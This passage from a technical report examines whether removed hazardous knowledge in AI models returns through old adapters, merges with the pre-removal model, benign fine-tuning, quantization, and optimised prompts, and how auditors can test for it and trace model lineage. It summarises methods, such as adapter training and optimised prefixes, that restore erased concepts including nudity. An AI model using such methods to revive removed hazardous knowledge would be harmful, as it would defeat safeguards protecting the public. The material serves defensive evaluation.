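The adapter could also counteract the removal without containing any of the removed material. If unlearning lowered a weight by 0.6 and the mathematics training raised the same weight by 0.2, applying the adapter reverses a third of the change at that weight. The mathematics training was not designed to undo the removal, so such overlaps should be partly accidental and may either reverse the unlearning's changes or add to them. They are more likely to matter where the unlearning altered weights that M1 also needs for mathematics.

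No published experiment appears to have attached an old adapter to an unlearned language model and measured whether the knowledge returned. The closest evidence comes from developers who wanted their adapters to keep working after ordinary updates to the base model. *PortLLM* (Khan, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained adapters on Mistral-7B, updated the base model with further pretraining, and attached the old adapters unchanged. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the updated model scored 15.2% without an adapter, 41.3% with the old one and 35.0% with a newly trained one. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the corresponding scores were 87.5%, 90.2% and 90.7%.

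Khan and colleagues explain this by showing that the difference between the old and new adapters is very small compared with the full weights. The task scores are more convincing than this comparison, which is weak evidence because any adapter is small next to the full weights.

Xu and colleagues found that old adapters lost more performance. They trained an adapter on Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the base model on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news, in that order. At every stage, the old adapter did worse than it had on the original base but better than no adapter. It worked best on the last of the four updated models, so the loss did not simply grow with further training.

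Accuracy also depended on the strengths of the base update and the adapter. Adding both at full strength gave 35.6% accuracy on a task of sorting newsgroup posts. Reducing the base update to 0.6 and raising the adapter to 1.9 gave 77.2%. On a general knowledge test, the best strengths were 0.3 for the base update and 1.8 for the adapter. If the base update were a removal, a developer who tuned the strengths for task accuracy could end up applying it at only 30% strength.

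These updates added knowledge and were not meant to disrupt any, so they cannot show how an old adapter would behave after unlearning. Still, they make it unwise to assume that changing the base model disables an adapter. If an adapter keeps the skill it was trained for after the change, it may also keep other things it learned.

Larger changes to the base do prevent direct reuse. *Heirloom* describes an upgrade in which the new model has fewer layers, a different design for most of them and a different vocabulary, so the old adapter does not fit. The study instead trains the new model with the old personalised model as its teacher.

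Developers can also convert an adapter to work with a different model. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) does this without training data for language models from different families, such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma. It aligns the main directions in the two models' weights and projects the old update onto the new model. *LoRA-X* (2025) converts specially constructed adapters between versions of image models, including from a full model to a smaller distilled one. A converted adapter may be newer than the removal and fit M1, but its content still comes from training on an older model. The record should therefore give both the original adapter's history and the conversion date.

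### Reusing a model with an adapter already folded in

Suppose a colleague of the developer had folded the mathematics adapter into M0 and saved the result, M0 + a, as "maths model". If the developer later uses that file as the base for a release, d will be missing entirely, and no step in the release process will look like a reversal. The same loss occurs when a script subtracts the wrong base from a specialist, as described in the earlier section on merging.

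The name of such a file may mention the adapter but not the base, so its size is a better guide to what it contains. At 16 bits per weight, a complete model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes, while a LoRA adapter for it is usually a small fraction of that size. A 14-gigabyte file therefore contains a base model, and the checker needs to know which one.

If the developer still has M0, subtracting its weights from the file's weights shows whether the file was built from M0. When the file is M0 with a rank-16 adapter merged in, the difference is zero in every matrix that the adapter did not change. In the others, it has a rank of at most 16, apart from rounding errors. The subtraction also recovers the adapter's update, which the developer can add to M1 to rebuild the merged model with the removal in place. The developer still has to check the adapter's training data.

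### Training a new adapter after the removal

An adapter can make the removed knowledge usable again even if it was trained only on M1 and never on M0. M1's own weights stay frozen during this training, so checking that the base file is unchanged would not reveal the problem. The most detailed evidence comes from text-to-image models.

These models, called diffusion models, start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, guided by the user's prompt. Developers use concept erasure, a form of unlearning, to stop them from drawing a particular person, object or artistic style. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues showed in *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) that ordinary fine-tuning can bring erased concepts back, an effect they call concept resurgence.

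The researchers applied seven erasure methods to two versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image model. In one task, they erased 100 celebrities and then fine-tuned the model on randomly chosen pictures of other celebrities. In another, they erased cars, ships and birds and then fine-tuned it on other objects. The table covers four of the methods and shows how often automatic classifiers recognised the erased subject in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

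| Erasure method | Celebrities, before fine-tuning | Celebrities, after | Objects, before fine-tuning | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

EraseDiff had appeared to remove the celebrities completely, but most of them returned after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning images did not show the erased people, so the model must have kept enough information to draw them. Some models also drew an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car when the prompt asked for an aeroplane.

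Suriyakumar and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified linear model, some resurgence is inevitable if the changes made by fine-tuning overlap at all with the directions that the erasure suppressed. The amount depends on the size of the overlap and on how easily the weights move in those directions. This is a reason to expect the amount of resurgence to vary with the fine-tuning data, even when none of the data shows the erased concept.

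Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) tested adapters directly in *Memory Self-Regeneration*. Their method, MemoRa, needs only the unlearned model and a few images of the erased concept. It runs the model backwards from each image towards the noise that could have produced it, blends the results to create more training images, and trains a LoRA adapter on them. They used it to restore nudity to versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The next table gives the share of test prompts that produced nudity, first with ordinary wording and then with wording optimised to defeat the erasure. The last column gives FID, which measures how much a model's images differ from real ones; lower is better. The original model's FID was 17.0.

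| Erasure method | Ordinary prompts, before and after MemoRa | Optimised prompts, before and after | FID before MemoRa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20.4% → 68.3% | 73.2% → 91.6% | 18.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.7% → 24.7% | 21.8% → 62.0% | 19.2 |
| SalUn | 1.4% → 9.2% | 18.3% → 54.9% | 33.5 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 7.0% | 2.1% → 47.2% | 233.2 |
| SHS | 0.0% → 0.0% | 6.3% → 9.2% | 129.3 |

EraseDiff and SHS resisted the adapter best with ordinary prompts, but they had also ruined the model's images, so their resistance is of little use. With SalUn and EraseDiff, the adapter made the erased content slightly more likely to appear with ordinary prompts and much easier to reach for someone trying to recover it. A checker who used only ordinary prompts would have missed the larger increase.

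A test by Li, Liu and colleagues (November 2026) comes closer to the invented pipeline because the original model supplied the training data. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, they erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods. They then used the original model to generate 2,000 images in that style from 200 prompts. For each erased model, they trained a new rank-4 adapter on these images for 100 steps of one image each, so each adapter trained on at most 100 of them.

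They measured the erasure rate, the share of images in which a classifier did not detect the style. It ended between 1.5% and 18.5% for ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune, though UCE's rate was only 43.5% before the adapter. The researchers' own method, CeFlune, fell from 99% to 6.5% after 50 steps and to 0% after 100. CeFlune had resisted attacks through prompts and other inputs better on average than any method they compared it with, so resistance to such attacks is poor evidence that a removal will withstand a new adapter.

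AdvUnlearn held up much better, falling only from 92% to 72.5%. It changes the text encoder, which converts the prompt into signals for the image generator. The new adapters were in the image generator, so they may have been in the wrong place to reverse the erasure. This result does not show that AdvUnlearn is safe, since it lost much of its protection against optimised prompts in the MemoRa tests.

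UCE's results also differ between studies. Its erasure barely changed when the fine-tuning images excluded the erased celebrities and objects, but it offered little protection when the images showed the erased style. The comparison is loose because the studies also erased different kinds of subject, but it fits the evidence from language models that training on data close to the removed subject more reliably restores what was removed.

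### How far the image results apply to language models

LoRA uses the same arithmetic in both kinds of model, and harmless fine-tuning can revive removed knowledge in both. For language models, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax, the form of the sentences, as a hidden cause. If that is right, searching an adapter's training data for the removed subject could miss the examples that revive the knowledge.

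The recovery rates are less transferable to other kinds of knowledge. A classifier can recognise Van Gogh's style in an image that gets many details wrong, but an address or a laboratory protocol is useful only if the details are right. The Van Gogh test also lacked a filtered control, meaning a model that had never encountered the style. A hundred images might be enough to teach a rank-4 adapter the style even on such a model, so the test cannot separate revived knowledge from knowledge supplied by the training images. The celebrity experiment is stronger evidence of dormant knowledge, because the model recovered people who were absent from the fine-tuning data.

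For a language model, these results justify testing every adapter trained after the removal, including those trained on harmless data. We cannot use them to predict how many training steps would restore a hazard score, or whether the score would rise at all.

### Checks for each adapter

The checker should first establish which base model each adapter was trained on, preferably from the base file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. In practice, two files with the same hash are identical. Files with different hashes may still hold the same weights, because saving weights in another number format changes the hash. If the hashes differ, the checker has to compare the weights themselves.

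An adapter finished before the removal cannot have been trained on M1, but a later one may have been trained on M0 if the developer kept a copy, so the training date alone does not always identify the base model. An adapter trained over several sessions needs a date and base model recorded for each session.

The developer should also describe the adapter's training data, including any that another model generated. If M0 generated any of it, the checks on teachers apply here. There is also reason to record the adapter's rank, since Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning depends on it.

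Finally, the developer should say whether each adapter is a separate file or already merged into the base model, the scale at which it is applied, and whether the removal depends on an adapter. A provider may attach many adapters to the same base model, and a hazard score for the base alone does not cover those combinations, so the developer should test each one as users will receive it.

The mathematics adapter in the pipeline was trained on M0 before the removal and is stored as a separate file. If the developer still has the mathematics data, it could train a new adapter on the cleaned model with little compute, which would remove one line of descent from M0. The new adapter could still revive dormant knowledge, so it would need the same test as the old one.

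## Testing whether the knowledge has returned and which step brought it back

The mathematics adapter completes the release in the invented pipeline, but the only hazard score in the developer's record, 28%, is for M1. The checks described so far identify steps that might have brought back the removed biology knowledge. The developer has to test the release to find out whether any of them did.

### Choosing models and questions

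The developer should give the same hazard test to M0, M1, the model after each later step, and the release. It should test the release with the system prompt, adapters and number format that users will receive. M0's score is the most that could come back, and M1's is the starting point. A filtered control, if one exists, gives the score a model can reach without the removed knowledge. That score may be above the 25% expected from guessing, because general knowledge of biology is enough to answer some questions.

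The developer should keep some test questions out of the unlearning, because it might suppress only the wordings it uses. The test should include written answers as well as multiple choice. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, placed an optimised string of tokens before each question to an unlearned model. This restored nearly all of the original accuracy when they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but helped little when they compared the full text of the answers.

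A model's score on direct questions can also depend on which words it is told to focus on. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, identified the words in each question that had most helped the original model to answer. They then told the unlearned model to focus on those words, which could not have supplied the answer because they came from the question. Across six unlearning methods, the average recovery rate was 51.2% for news articles and 30.7% for the Harry Potter books, without any change to the weights. But the researchers tried several combinations of words per question, so some of the successes may have been due to chance.

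Longer optimised prompts can themselves supply answers. Feng and colleagues estimated that a 100-token prefix can hold about 1,500 bits, and that about 1,430 bits would be enough to produce the 55% accuracy an earlier study had recovered with such a prefix. They tested this by optimising a prefix on a copy of a small Llama model that had memorised the hazard test, then using the same prefix on the ordinary model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. A checker who uses optimised prompts should therefore try them on the control too.

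### Reading a relearning test

A relearning test can detect knowledge that the checker's prompts fail to bring out. The checker briefly fine-tunes a copy of the release, measures its score at regular intervals, and does the same with a filtered control. Both models should improve if the fine-tuning data covers the removed subject, but if the release improves much faster, its weights probably still contained the knowledge.

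In the image-classifier experiment by Siddiqui and colleagues described earlier, fine-tuning on the retained pictures alone raised accuracy on the forgotten ones from about 50% to nearly 100% for several unlearning methods, while the retrained control stayed at about 50%. The fine-tuning data contained none of the forgotten pictures, so the difference must have come from what unlearning left in the weights. Recovery was slightly weaker when new pictures replaced the retained ones, so a checker should use the original retained data if it is available.

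Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, found similar recovery in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about one billion weights. The forget set was a tenth of a collection of questions and answers about fictional authors. They measured extraction strength:

extraction strength = 1 − k/L

L is the length of an answer in tokens, and k is the fewest opening tokens the model must be given to complete the rest exactly. If a model needs the first 15 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 0.25.

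Gradient ascent lowered extraction strength to 0.033. One pass of fine-tuning on the retained answers raised it to 0.392, while a control that had never trained on the forget set went from 0.060 to 0.059. The unlearned model had scored zero for general usefulness before this fine-tuning, so its low extraction strength was partly a sign that the model was broken. Repairing the model also restored the forgotten answers.

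Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned on the forget and retain sets together. The table shows extraction strength after different numbers of passes. FRP, their own method, sets to zero the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

| Passes | Control | RMU | Negative preference optimization | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
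| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

RMU had the lowest score before fine-tuning and recovered fastest. FRP started level with the control, but after one pass it scored almost as high as the control did after five. By the tenth pass, the control had learned much of the forget set, so a score of 0.365 at that point would not be evidence of dormant knowledge. Without the control, a checker could not distinguish relearning from new learning.

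*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports a better result, in which a variant of negative preference optimization stayed close to the control throughout relearning on a tenth of the forget set.

The test's settings can decide its outcome. With a simple optimiser called SGD, the RMU model in Chen and colleagues' tests stayed at 0.035. With their usual optimiser, fine-tuning on the forget set alone left it at 0.038, probably in part because such a small dataset gives few training steps. Another optimiser, Adafactor, damaged every model, including the control. A checker should therefore try several settings and confirm that at least one restores knowledge to a model whose removal is known to be shallow, such as a copy of M0 unlearned with RMU. If none does, the test cannot detect suppressed knowledge in the release.

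Recovery can also peak partway through fine-tuning and then decline. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* recommends fine-tuning on every dataset for the same number of steps, measuring recovery after each step and reporting the highest score. On this measure, meaningless filler text restored about as much of the Harry Potter material as text about the books did. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, so the checker should compare it with the control's highest score.

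If the fine-tuning data contains the test answers, the test measures little more than memorisation. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by unlearning a whole forget set, fine-tuning on 80% of it and testing on the other 20%. On questions about cyberattacks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6% originally, 28.7% after unlearning with RMU and 54.6% after relearning. With the paper's most resistant combination of methods, relearning raised the score from 25.9% to only 31.6%.

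A control is still needed even when the test questions are separate from the training questions. Phi-1.5 was released before the collection of fictional authors existed, so it could not have had dormant knowledge of any of them. Yet when Feng and colleagues fine-tuned it on questions about some of the authors, its accuracy on questions it had not trained on improved significantly. It may have learned patterns in how the questions were written.

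Slow recovery can be mistaken for evidence of removal, since a badly damaged model may learn everything slowly. *Beyond Data Filtering* checked for this by comparing its cleaned model with filtered models of equal general ability, whose pretraining had stopped early. A checker can do the same if the developer saved checkpoints of the control.

### Finding the step responsible

Suppose the release scores 51%. To find out why, the developer can rebuild it with one step left out and see how far the score falls. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a training stage in this way:

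effect of a stage = behaviour of the final model − behaviour of the model built without that stage

Leaving out a step can change more than the developer intends. The merge in the pipeline averages M1 + f with M0, which halves both the removal d and the instruction tuning f. Without the merge, d and f both return to full strength. If the developer instead replaces M0 with M1 in the average, the result is

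(M1 + f)/2 + M1/2 = M1 + f/2 = M0 + d + f/2

The instruction tuning remains at half strength, so the only difference is the missing half of the removal. Replacing a parent model is therefore often a cleaner test than omitting a step. The same applies to replacing data. For example, Google DeepMind kept its prompts and replaced Gemini's answers with Olmo's.

The table shows invented results for all eight ways of using M0 or M1 in the three steps. Each score is the mean over five builds with different random seeds.

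| Instruction data written by | Tuned model averaged with | Adapter trained on | Hazard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | M1 | M1 | 28.4% |
| M0 | M1 | M1 | 29.2% |
| M1 | M0 | M1 | 30.0% |
| M1 | M1 | M0 | 29.4% |
| M0 | M0 | M1 | 30.8% |
| M0 | M1 | M0 | 30.3% |
| M1 | M0 | M0 | 50.1% |
| M0 | M0 | M0 (the release) | 51.0% |

Suppose the scores of builds from the same recipe have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two means is then 1.5 × √(2/5), or about 0.95 points, so a difference of less than about two points could easily be chance. Using M0 in any single step raises the score by at most 1.6 points, but using it in both the merge and the adapter raises it by 21.7 points.

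The two steps interact because neither alone restores enough of the right answer's lead. Suppose the right answer to a question leads by 2 points in M0, and unlearning lowers that lead by 7, to −5. The merge alone restores half the loss, which brings the lead to −1.5. The old adapter alone happens to add 2 points, which brings it to −3. The model still gets the question wrong in either case, but with both steps the lead is 0.5 and the model gets it right.

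Replacing one parent of the release at a time shows that most of the rise in the score required both M0 and the old adapter. The score falls by 20.7 points without M0 in the merge and by 20.2 without the old adapter. These effects add up to 40.9 points, but the score rose by only 22.6, so they cannot be separate shares of the rise. A developer who only tested after each step would see the score jump when the adapter was added, and would blame the adapter alone. The developer can prevent most of the rise by replacing either parent, but should record both as causes.

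If the build that uses M1 throughout had scored 50%, M0 would not have been the cause, and the most likely explanation would be that the later training had revived dormant knowledge.

Building all 40 models takes only 20 training runs, five seeds for each of two versions of the instruction tuning and two of the adapter. The models are then made by averaging and adding the resulting weights. But the number of combinations doubles with each further step, so ten steps would give 1,024. A practical order is to replace every suspect parent at once, then one at a time, and to test pairs only if the single replacements don't account for the rise.

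Zhang and colleagues also estimate a stage's effect without retraining, by tracing how each training update would have carried through to the final weights and adding up the effects. This could help in choosing which steps to rebuild first. However, the sum leaves out interactions between stages, and the method covers training updates but not merges, so it could miss the cause in this example.

### The order of steps and compression

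The order of the steps can change the result. If the developer had attached the adapter before the merge, averaging would have halved the adapter as well, giving M0 + d/2 + f/2 + a/2. In the single-question example, the lead would have been −0.5, and the model would still have answered incorrectly.

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, studied such effects across 417 combinations of compression, unlearning and knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a model. They measured order sensitivity as the absolute difference between the scores from applying step A before step B and from applying B before A. The better order differed even between two similar compression methods. Editing facts before compressing worked better with GPTQ, while compressing first worked better with AWQ. They also found that compression often made unlearning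 less successful, and that general ability scores were a poor guide to whether two steps worked together.

Compression needs particular attention because it often happens after the developer has finished testing. One common kind is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. In 2024, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* reported that, after unlearning with methods that protect general ability, models kept on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

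*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) attributes this to the small size of typical unlearning updates. In one simple 4-bit scheme, the developer divides the largest weight in a row by 7 and rounds every weight in the row to the nearest multiple of the result. If the largest weight is 0.70, the multiples are 0.10 apart. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.28, rounding erases the change, because both values round to 0.30. A change survives only if it moves the weight past a midpoint between two multiples, such as 0.35.

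*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) includes a retrained control in its tests. These scores measure how much of the exact text of the Harry Potter books each model reproduced:

| Model | Before 4-bit quantization | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7 | 94.0 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 | 71.3 |
| Negative preference optimization with a retain-set penalty | 0.0 | 49.2 |
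| RMU | 11.1 | 8.4 |

After quantization, a model unlearned with gradient difference still reproduced none of the text, but its score on questions about the books rose from 0 to 29.0. The retrained control scored 24.4 after quantization, so much of the increase may reflect ordinary guessing rather than recovered knowledge.

General ability tests are a poor way to detect the return of removed knowledge. In *DurableUn* (2026), 4-bit rounding exposed forgotten content again, while accuracy on retained content hardly changed. The method that removed content most effectively at full precision was also the most easily undone by rounding.

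Compression does not always restore knowledge. *KUDA* (2026) presents an unlearning method that kept knowledge from returning under 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, and Siddiqui and colleagues found no such recovery in their image classifiers. In a two-week student project, *Does routine compression undo LLM unlearning?*, pruning a model with one billion weights closed at most 42% of the gap in answer probability, and in a sample of 20 questions the model still did not write the forgotten facts. In the pruning experiment described earlier, also a student project, an eight-billion-weight model showed almost complete recovery on the same kind of data. Because results vary this much, the developer has to test each compressed version that users can download, even if the full version passed.

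### Working without a filtered control

Few developers of large models have a filtered control, and Shankar and colleagues note that most studies rely on indirect measures instead. Training a pair of small models, one filtered and one unlearned, and assuming that the larger model would behave similarly would probably make the removal look too good. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that the gap in resistance between filtering and RMU widens as models grow. At 1.8 billion weights, the RMU model needed about one-thirteenth as many tokens to recover as a model trained with the unwanted tokens removed.

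Another substitute is to teach a copy of M0 some invented facts, unlearn them, and use the untouched M0 as the control. However, invented facts may be unusually easy to remove. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, fine-tuning at first recovered unlearned birthdays, but the researchers then found that some names in their data had two different birthdays. After they corrected this, they could no longer recover anything. They warned that facts added by fine-tuning may be an unreliable guide to unlearning in general, so the results on fictional authors also call for caution.

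The relearning test takes little compute. Chen and colleagues' shortest version took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor for a model with one billion weights, and over an hour for one with 14 billion. They also propose a score that measures whether the removal changed weights that matter mainly for the forget set. Computing it takes at most about four minutes and needs no fine-tuning. Across 30 models, the score predicted recovery better than the distance between the original and unlearned weights did, with a rank correlation of −0.78 against −0.36. But it distinguishes poorly among ordinary unlearning methods, so it can help decide which models to test first and cannot replace the relearning test.

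Without a control, a rapid rise in scores on separate questions is still a strong warning, especially after fine-tuning on text that leaves out the subject. A flat curve rules out recovery only for the data, optimiser and number of steps that the checker tried. For example, the RMU model that stayed at 0.035 under SGD reached 0.461 after a single pass with different settings.

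## Finding a parent model or teacher that the record leaves out

Rebuilding a release with one step changed works only for steps that appear in the record. If the developer in the invented pipeline had left the merge with M0 out of the record, an auditor would not have known to replace that parent. The auditor would then have to look for evidence of the missing model in the release's weights, its outputs or the developer's internal files.

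### Why records leave models out

Many omissions are innocent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models, lacked information about their lineage. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stated lineage can be wrong without bad intent, for example because someone forgot an entry or a third party uploaded a copy.

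Datasets are even easier to lose track of, because text can be saved without the name of the model that wrote it. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming model, X-Coder-SFT-Qwen3-8B, that was trained on answers to prompts from OpenAI's o3-mini. The answers came from several models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen model. If the developers had saved only the prompts and answers, a colleague reusing the file years later might not have been able to name any of the models that wrote them.

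Other omissions may be deliberate. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models in breach of the suppliers' terms. The agencies say the companies used proxy services to get around regional restrictions and spread their requests over several providers to avoid detection. A developer who obtained training data this way would have an obvious reason not to name the teacher.

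The advisory also shows how difficult it is for outsiders to work out which teacher trained which student. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original R1, so that entry can only refer to a later version of R1 or V3.

### Testing whether two models share an ancestor

An auditor who has the weights of two models can test whether they started from the same random weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) does this using the order of a network's hidden units, the small computing elements inside its layers. A developer can reorder these units without changing the model's output, as long as their connections move with them. Similar units would therefore be in the same positions in two independently trained models only by chance, whereas fine-tuning usually leaves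 each unit where it was.

The test has three steps:

1. Pair each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, using every unit once.
2. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order.
3. Combine the results from all layers into a p-value, the probability that independent models would match at least this well.

Two independent models with four units each would have them in the same order one time in 24. One layer of Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 such units, so a close match there is practically impossible by chance.

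Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the same architecture and identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. Their two main tests gave the related pairs p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models had trained on 750 billion further tokens, more than a third of the number used in the original training.

Reordering the hidden units after fine-tuning defeats these tests. Zhu and colleagues designed a more robust test that uses two sets of signals within each layer. The layer multiplies these signals unit by unit, so reordering one set requires reordering the other in the same way. The test matches units between two models separately for each set of signals, then checks whether the two matchings agree. It still recognised a related model after the researchers retrained any one of its 32 feedforward layers from scratch. It also identified which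 layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had probably reused in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B, so it could detect a model assembled from parts of others.

The robust test's result is not an exact p-value, though it behaved like one on 141 unrelated pairs. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random weights and compared them at four points in training. At one of those points, the robust test gave 0.027, so an auditor using the common 5% threshold would have wrongly flagged the pair as related. An auditor can use a much stricter threshold because related pairs give values extremely close to zero.

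Neither version can find a teacher, because a student that started from its own random weights counts as independent of the model it imitated. Both versions also fail to distinguish a parent from a sibling. In the pipeline, the record already lists M0 as the source of M1, so the release would test as related to M0 whether or not the developer had merged M0 back in.

### Recovering a family tree from weights

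Horwitz and colleagues try to work out which model came from which. They first link the models whose weights are closest. To tell which model in each link is the parent, they use kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values the weights contain. Kurtosis tends to rise during pretraining and fall during fine-tuning, so the auditor needs to know which kind of training took place. An algorithm then finds the tree that best fits the distances and directions.

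They tested this mainly on image classifiers, in collections of 105 models descended from five unrelated ancestors. The method identified every parent when the models used LoRA with varying ranks, and 94% of them when training had changed all the weights. In trees that mixed the two kinds of training, accuracy was about 90%. Compression did little to hide the relationships, and removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by only 4%.

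The method assigns each model a single parent, so it cannot represent a merge properly. Horwitz and colleagues describe only a preliminary experiment on identifying both parents of a merged model.

### Fitting the release as a merge

An auditor who has the likely parents can test for a merge directly. Suppose the release is a mixture of M1 and M0, with an unknown share w of M1:

release = w × M1 + (1 − w) × M0

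For each weight, dividing the release's distance from M0 by M1's distance from M0 then gives a separate estimate of w. The invented example below has four weights. The last two columns repeat the calculation with another model, Q, in place of M0.

| M0 | M1 | Release | Share of M1, if the other parent is M0 | Q | Share of M1, if the other parent is Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
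| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.30 |

For the first weight, the calculation is (0.58 − 1.00) / (0.40 − 1.00) = 0.70. The other three weights also give 0.70, which fits a merge of 70% M1 and 30% M0. With Q, the four weights do not all give the same proportion.

Real weights contain rounding errors and later changes, so the auditor would use least squares, which finds the single share that leaves the smallest total squared error. With d = M1 − M0, the formula is

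w = Σ (release − M0) × d / Σ d²

where the sums run over all the weights. For the example, this gives 0.399 / 0.570 = 0.70. With Q in place of M0, least squares gives 0.75, which looks just as plausible. Only the errors left after fitting reveal the problem. They are zero with M0 and as large as 0.11 with Q.

The release in the pipeline is M0 + d/2 + f/2 + a, where f is the change from instruction tuning and a is the change from the mathematics adapter. If f and a have little overall overlap with d, the formula gives a value close to 0.5. A release built from M1 without the merge would give a value close to 1.

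A value below 1 can come from a merge or from later training that reversed part of the removal. A plain average shrinks d by the same factor everywhere, whereas training would probably reverse it unevenly, so the auditor should fit each layer separately and check whether the values agree. For a TIES merge, the auditor should also look at individual weights.

No published study appears to have measured how often such a fit fails on language models. The fit also requires copies of both M0 and M1, and an outside auditor may have neither.

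An omitted adapter is harder to isolate by this method. If the developer had only merged an adapter into a known model, the difference in weights would have a low rank (see the section on adapters). Here, instruction tuning may have changed every weight, which would hide that pattern. To isolate the adapter, the auditor would need the model from just before the developer added it.

### Finding a parent from outputs

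Someone who can only send prompts to a model can still look for its parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives the model and a candidate parent the same short random prompts and counts how often both choose the same next token. The test then replaces the candidate with unrelated models of a similar kind, which serve as controls. The candidate counts as the parent only if it agrees with the model significantly more often than every control does.

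Suppose the candidate agrees with the tested model on 40% of prompts, and the closest control does so on 36%. With 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 3,000 prompts, it is about 1.3 points, so the same gap is more than three standard errors.

On two collections totaling over 600 models, the test found 80–90% of the derived models using 3,000 prompts, and 90–95% of the parents it named were correct. With more prompts, it found more true parents but also named more false ones, because it began to detect similarities between unrelated models.

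Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, 55% of the named parents were correct in one collection and fewer than 10% in the other, which was more varied. Nikolić and colleagues tested only models with at most four billion weights, and did not test cases where developers deliberately alter a model's outputs to hide its origin.

A merged model has more than one parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of source models, with a chosen level of confidence that the set includes every true source among the candidates.

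Ogawa and colleagues use a model's probabilities to find the direction of descent as well. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on arithmetic and then fine-tunes a copy of it on translation. The copy should predict both sets of training examples better than the original base does, but compared with its parent it should improve only on translation. The researchers therefore give each candidate parent this score:

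largest improvement − the larger of (second-largest improvement, largest decline)

The true parent should score highest, because the child improves clearly on one task and changes little on the others. In 25 small family trees of language models, this method identified the right parent 74% of the time when the researchers had the actual training examples. Accuracy fell to 56% when they used similar examples that the models had not trained on. Random guessing would have been right 12.5% to 17% of the time. When the researchers used the weights, they found every parent–child link, but not which model in each pair was the parent.

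The method needs a list of all the fine-tuning tasks and assumes that no model in the family is missing, so an undisclosed intermediate model could make its results wrong. It does not cover merges.

### Tracing a student to its teacher

Similar wording is weak evidence of a particular teacher. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that shared word sequences did not reliably identify a model's teacher. Patterns in the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech worked better, provided the teacher was on a fixed list of candidates.

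Rawat and colleagues obtained much better results by comparing the student with an earlier checkpoint of the same model. They collected each candidate teacher's answers to a set of prompts and measured how well the student and the checkpoint predicted them. Suppose the student's prediction error is 0.90 on teacher A's answers and 0.80 on teacher B's, while the checkpoint's errors were 1.20 and 0.85. Training reduced the error by 0.30 for A and only 0.05 for B, which points to A. The student's error is lower on B's answers, but those were already easier to predict before the training.

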